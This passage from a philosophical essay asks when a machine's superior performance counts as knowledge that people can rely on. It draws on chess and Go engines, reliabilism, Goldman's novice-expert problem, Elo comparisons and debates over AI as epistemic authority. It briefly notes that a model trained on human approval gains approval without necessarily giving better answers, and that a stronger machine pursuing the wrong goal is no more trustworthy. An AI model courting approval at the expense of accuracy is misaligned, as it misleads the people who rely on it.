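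Some of the change in attitudes to slavery passes this kind of test. Slavery's defenders often made false claims about what enslaved people could learn or feel, and they excused treatment they would have called a crime if done to them. A machine could have pointed out the false claims and the double standard without any moral knowledge its makers lacked. Other disagreements would remain after such corrections. Two people may agree on everything known about how pigs live and what they feel, apply their principles consistently, and still disagree about how much a pig's pain matters compared with cheap meat. It is hard to see how a machine could show either of them to be wrong without first taking a side.

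## When may better performance be called better knowledge, and be relied on?

The rules of chess determine who won, so we can establish that a machine plays better without first taking a position on values. Some critics accept that machines win but still deny that they judge anything. In practice, most people play too badly to tell a brilliant program from a merely good one from its moves.

### Reckoning and judgment

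In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote Eliza, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. According to Just Tech's summary of his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he distinguished deciding from choosing. Deciding is computation, so we can eventually program computers to do it. Choosing takes judgment, which can include things that can't be calculated, such as emotion. He concluded that we should never let computers make important decisions, because they will always lack compassion and wisdom.

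He held that, however intelligent machines become, there are "some acts of thought that ought to be attempted only by humans", as quoted in Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025). He was even willing to consider an advanced robot a kind of animal, but he thought its intelligence would remain "alien to genuine human problems and concerns", in a passage that Today in Science History reproduces.

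Brian Cantwell Smith, a professor at the University of Toronto, made a similar distinction in his 2019 book *Reckoning and Judgment*. He uses "reckoning" for the calculative rationality that computers excel at, including deep learning. Judgment, as the University of Toronto summarizes his book, is dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. According to Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, he thinks the obstacle to machine judgment is how algorithms engage with the world, so more computing power wouldn't remove it. A network that recognizes cows by the pasture behind them seems to fit his description, since it sorts pictures with no concern for whether there is a cow.

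By Smith's definition, no chess program has judgment. A grandmaster's instant preference for a bishop over a knight wouldn't count as judgment either, because it isn't deliberative or ethical. Ashby's question was only about selecting better moves. If we call this reckoning, the question becomes whether a machine can reckon better than its designer by rules the designer couldn't have written, and the evidence from chess doesn't change.

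The distinction matters more for Ashby's social example. Somebody has to care about unemployment and violence before a machine can look for a society with less of them. Weizenbaum could call the machine's search "deciding" and the selection of aims "choosing". He could also say that a person should sentence criminals even if a machine's sentences led to fewer crimes. If he means that decisions made without compassion turn out worse, we can test that, but no record of success could refute the view that handing some decisions to machines is wrong however they turn out.

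### Knowing without being able to say why

A strong player often can't explain why a move looks right to him. Whether he knows it is right depends on what knowledge requires. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) describes process reliabilism, a theory that the philosopher Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s. Under this theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs in the relevant circumstances. The player's feeling can give him knowledge if such feelings are usually right. Someone who picks the same move by tossing a coin has a true belief only by luck.

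Internalists also require that the believer have access to whatever justifies the belief, such as a reason he could give. In 1980 the philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined a man called Norman who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he, or anyone, has such a power. Norman finds himself believing, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour thought that Norman was irrational to believe this and so didn't know it.

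A chess network that rates a position without giving reasons is in some ways like Norman. If Norman wrote down his visions, compared them with the newspapers for a year and found them accurate, he would have a good reason to believe the next one, even with no idea how clairvoyance worked. A grandmaster's tournament record gives him the same kind of reason to trust his feelings about moves.

The network may not believe anything. Schmidt and Blatt doubt that today's language models have beliefs in the full sense. If the models don't, they know nothing, but their users could still learn from them, as we learn the temperature from a thermometer.

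In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) developed a theory for such cases, called computational reliabilism. Under this theory, a person's belief is justified if it results from a reliable computational process, even when nobody can follow every step. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process "epistemically opaque" to someone who doesn't know all the elements that matter for justifying its result. A network with 270 million weights is opaque to everyone in this sense.

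Users can't simply declare the process reliable; they still have to find out whether it is. Schmidt and Blatt point out that Durán and Formanek therefore ask for reasons after all. These are reasons to trust the machine, and a user can have them without having his own reason for the move it recommends. Reliabilists and internalists may disagree about whether Norman knew where the President was, but both could tell him to keep the diary before acting on his visions.

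### The novice and the experts

Plato asked in the *Charmides* whether a man could tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) considers a novice who hears two experts disagree and knows too little about the subject to rely on his own opinion. Goldman thought the novice could do somewhat better than the blind trust that the philosopher John Hardwig had attributed to laypeople, and he listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, assessments of their expertise (including formal credentials), signs of bias, and their past records.

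Experts' arguments are hard for a novice to use, because he can't check most of the premises or tell whether they support the conclusion. He may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman accepts this as a modest sign of greater expertise, but warns against relying on speed and smoothness, which a well-coached witness can also display. The warning applies with more force to language models, which write fluently whether or not they are right. A debate between two models gives the novice more evidence, but his own misunderstandings can still decide which side wins.

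Counting experts can mislead him as well. Let *H* be a claim, and let *X* and *Y* stand for two experts' endorsements of it. After hearing both, the novice should update his odds by

odds after = odds before × [P(X|H) / P(X|not H)] × [P(Y|X,H) / P(Y|X,not H)]

Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and each expert judges it correctly 80 per cent of the time, whether it is true or false. The first expert's endorsement multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4, which makes the claim 80 per cent likely. If a second expert independently endorses it, the odds multiply by 4 again and the probability rises to 94 per cent. But if the second expert repeats whatever the first one says, his endorsement multiplies the odds by 1, and the probability stays at 80 per cent. Goldman shows that even a follower who agrees with the first expert only 40 per cent of the time adds nothing if he is as likely to agree when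 that expert is wrong as when that expert is right.

A thousand copies of one language model are very close to such followers. Models from different companies aren't fully independent either, because they learned from much of the same text.

Credentials are better evidence of competence in people than in machines. We treat an exam as evidence of a doctor's wider competence because people who can answer the questions can usually do many related things, but a model may answer them without having those related abilities. Credentials can mislead us about people too. Dawes, who studied formulas with random weights, argued in a later book cited by Goldman that mental-health professionals had plenty of credentials but very doubtful expertise.

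The evidence about bias also changes when the expert is a machine. In a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs that Goldman reports, 38 per cent of those sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. A machine has no salary to protect, but the company that sells it is under social and economic pressure, and that company usually chooses the training and often publishes the test scores. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, therefore seems too generous in counting a machine's freedom from such pressure as a possible advantage.

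Goldman thought an expert's past record might be a novice's best evidence of expertise, and this kind of evidence also carries over best to machines. His example is the prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only an expert can assess it beforehand, but on the day anybody in Santa Fe can check it by looking up. If somebody keeps getting such predictions right, and each question has too many possible answers for guessing to work, the novice can infer that this person has some special knowledge without sharing it.

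Machines are easier to test in this way than people. A chess program can play ten thousand games overnight so that an outsider can measure its strength, which no grandmaster would do. But the results are only for the version tested, and the company may soon replace it.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

Suppose Ashby's father owns two chess programs that both beat him every time. His own games can't show him which is stronger, but he can make the programs play each other and count the points. A 400-point Elo gap gives the stronger program an expected score of 91 per cent, so ten games are often enough to reveal it. If the programs were equal and never drew, a given one would win nine or more of the ten only about 1 per cent of the time. A 10-point gap gives an expected score of 51.4 per cent, and he would need several thousand games to be sure of it.

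The father can also measure programs much stronger than he is. Under the rating formula, a player with a 400-point lead should score ten points for every one conceded. If three programs are spaced 400 points apart, the strongest leads the weakest by 800 and should outscore it a hundred to one, taking 99 per cent of the points. Through a series of opponents, each somewhat stronger than the last, he can therefore compare his own play with that of the best engine in the world. He has to trust the formula across the whole series, though, and it can fail when different groups of players rarely meet.

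In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky says that when he calls Kasparov a better chess player than some other grandmaster, he means that he expects Kasparov to win. He can't express the difference by predicting their moves, because he would guess the best move he could find himself, whichever of them was playing. If he could predict every one of Kasparov's moves, he could play just as well by making them himself. We should therefore expect a machine that outplays its designer to make moves the designer can't predict.

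He compares this with a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns, and he would be just as confident if they had started from another house. To make this prediction, he has to know what his friend wants and that his friend can drive and knows the way.

A reader quoted in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence* objects that coin tosses work the same way. Nobody can predict a single toss, but about half of a large number of tosses will be heads, and a coin isn't intelligent. However, the driver takes another road if the road to the airport is closed, while a coin does nothing to make up for it if the first ten tosses are all heads.

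We can predict what a machine will achieve only as well as we know its goal. When a model trains on human approval, we can safely predict that it will get more approval, but not that its answers will be better. If a machine was pursuing a different result from the one we wanted, making it stronger would give us no better reason to expect the result we wanted.

### When the record is a poor guide

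A novice deciding whether to trust an astronomer's prediction for 2130 can check the same astronomer's predictions for next year. Many important decisions can't be tested this quickly. If a machine recommended a new pension system, we might have to wait forty years for a single result, and wars, inventions and other laws would have affected that result too.

Even a long record may contain too few of the failures that matter most. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) discusses a facial-recognition program that nearly always identifies the right suspect but then accuses an innocent person. If that is its only error in 10,000 cases, its success rate is still 99.99 per cent. Humphreys argued that a sufficiently serious error should nevertheless make us withdraw our trust. Durán replies that such errors occur when one of our grounds for trusting the program was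 inadequate, incorrect or missing, so we should set conditions that catch the fault beforehand. This is sensible, but it helps only with faults we know how to look for.

Schmidt and Blatt take the simpler view that the required success rate depends on what is at stake. A program that is right 99 per cent of the time may be good enough to sort holiday photographs but much too unreliable to look for bombs.

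A perfect record can also stop being relevant. Durán describes navigation software that had worked correctly on the Ariane 4 rocket. Engineers reused it on Ariane 5 without properly checking that it suited the new rocket's flight. About 37 seconds after launch in 1996, the software tried to store the rocket's horizontal velocity in a format whose largest possible value is 32,767. The number was too big, and the rocket went off course and destroyed itself.

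The same thing can happen in games. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against a superhuman program, using an unusual encircling strategy that another program had discovered. The superhuman program's earlier victories over ordinary opponents were real, but they came in positions unlike the ones Pelrine created.

Medicine gives a less clear example. Durán (2025) says in *Beyond transparency* that IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, did well in the United States, but that in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its answers came close to those of local doctors. He concludes that an algorithm can be reliable in one place and not in another. But disagreement with local doctors doesn't show that Watson was wrong, and to judge that we would need to know what happened to the patients.

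In other cases the record measures the wrong thing. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they gave the photographs random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so it had found some real pattern in the original labels. Durán argues that who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and that no score justifies calling a stranger a criminal because of his mouth. The labels also recorded whom the authorities had convicted or wanted to arrest, so the network could have earned a perfect score by learning their prejudices.

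Durán therefore looks for signs of reliability beyond accuracy, including how carefully people built and tested the system, whether its categories agree with established science, and whether other researchers have criticized it and repeated its results. We judge microscopes in much the same way, by the optics they rely on as well as by what they have shown us before.

Duede goes further and argues that past success alone can't justify believing that a deep learning model is reliable. This seems too strong for chess. Four hundred games against varied opponents are good evidence about the next game, and the score measures everything that counts as success under the rules. His argument is stronger in science, where researchers often want to use a network on cases unlike any they have tested and don't know which differences will affect how well it works.

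The machine's record can also differ from that of the people who use it. Schmidt and Blatt imagine a police officer steering a robot through a suspected bomb laboratory when the screen shows "door, 100%". A developer who knows the system's weaknesses will treat this cautiously, while a newcomer may take it as certain. The same output then leads to a reliable belief in one person and an unreliable one in the other. Most users can't investigate the system themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt think these users will have to depend on certification by institutions that can. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes looking for a further sign of reliability in evidence that people and machines do better together.

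### Machines as authorities

If a machine has passed such tests, we still have to decide what to do when we disagree with it. Lange starts from the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition of an epistemic authority as someone who is much better placed than we are to gain knowledge in some field, who is able and prepared to help us, and whom we correctly believe to meet these conditions. Rico Hauswald argued in 2025 that some AI systems might qualify. Lange agrees, mostly for narrow, well-tested systems such as some that read medical scans.

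Preemptionism is the view that an authority's answer should replace our own reasons. Suppose a machine is right on 95 per cent of yes-or-no questions, you are right on 70 per cent, and your mistakes are independent of the machine's. You will disagree on 32 per cent of the questions, and the machine will be right in 89 per cent of those disagreements. If you overrule it whenever you feel unsure, you will usually replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

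Lange thinks this goes too far. An opaque machine may give a doctor a diagnosis without any reasons, and a doctor who has set her own reasons aside is then left with none. She may also assume that the machine has considered something only she knows. He proposes treating its answer as a weighty reason among others, and withholding deference in any of these cases:

- the question lies outside the field where people have validated the machine
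- there is evidence of bias or repeated errors
- a comparably reliable authority disagrees
- the user has relevant evidence that the machine probably didn't consider

Otherwise, the user should defer. In practice this is closer to preemptionism than it sounds. The last exception, the case of the broken leg, is dangerous because people seem to see it more often than it occurs. Lange also hopes that looking for exceptions will keep experts from losing their skills, but a doctor who almost always agrees with the machine may get too little practice to recognize when she shouldn't.

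Other philosophers object to calling machines authorities. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that AI can't be an expert, because expertise requires understanding. The University of Zurich's *New Publication* notice says they allow it only a weak authority in certain contexts. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, replies to Hauswald that language models can't be authorities if nobody can hold them accountable. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, defend the comparison with experts against another critic. They say the comparison is meant to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust, which doesn't require it to be an expert. They also say that something might be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

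This is partly a dispute about words, like the one over reckoning. A patient with a suspicious mole needs to know how often the program is right about moles like his, whatever we call the program. But the words may affect how people behave. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) observes that nobody treats a clock or a calculator as having expertise, but many people now treat chatbots that way. It links this deference to the reasoning chatbots display.

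Accountability can also give us a reason to rely on someone's judgment. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, points out that scientists rely on colleagues whose work they can't check, and that most accounts of science explain this by trust between people who can be held responsible. A surgeon who has done an operation only twice has little record to judge her by, but she could lose her licence and her reputation if she is careless. We can rely on a chess program without such a threat because we can check its record over many games. A machine that advises on rare and slow decisions has neither a long record nor anything of its own to lose, so we would have to hold responsible the people who built it or chose to use it.
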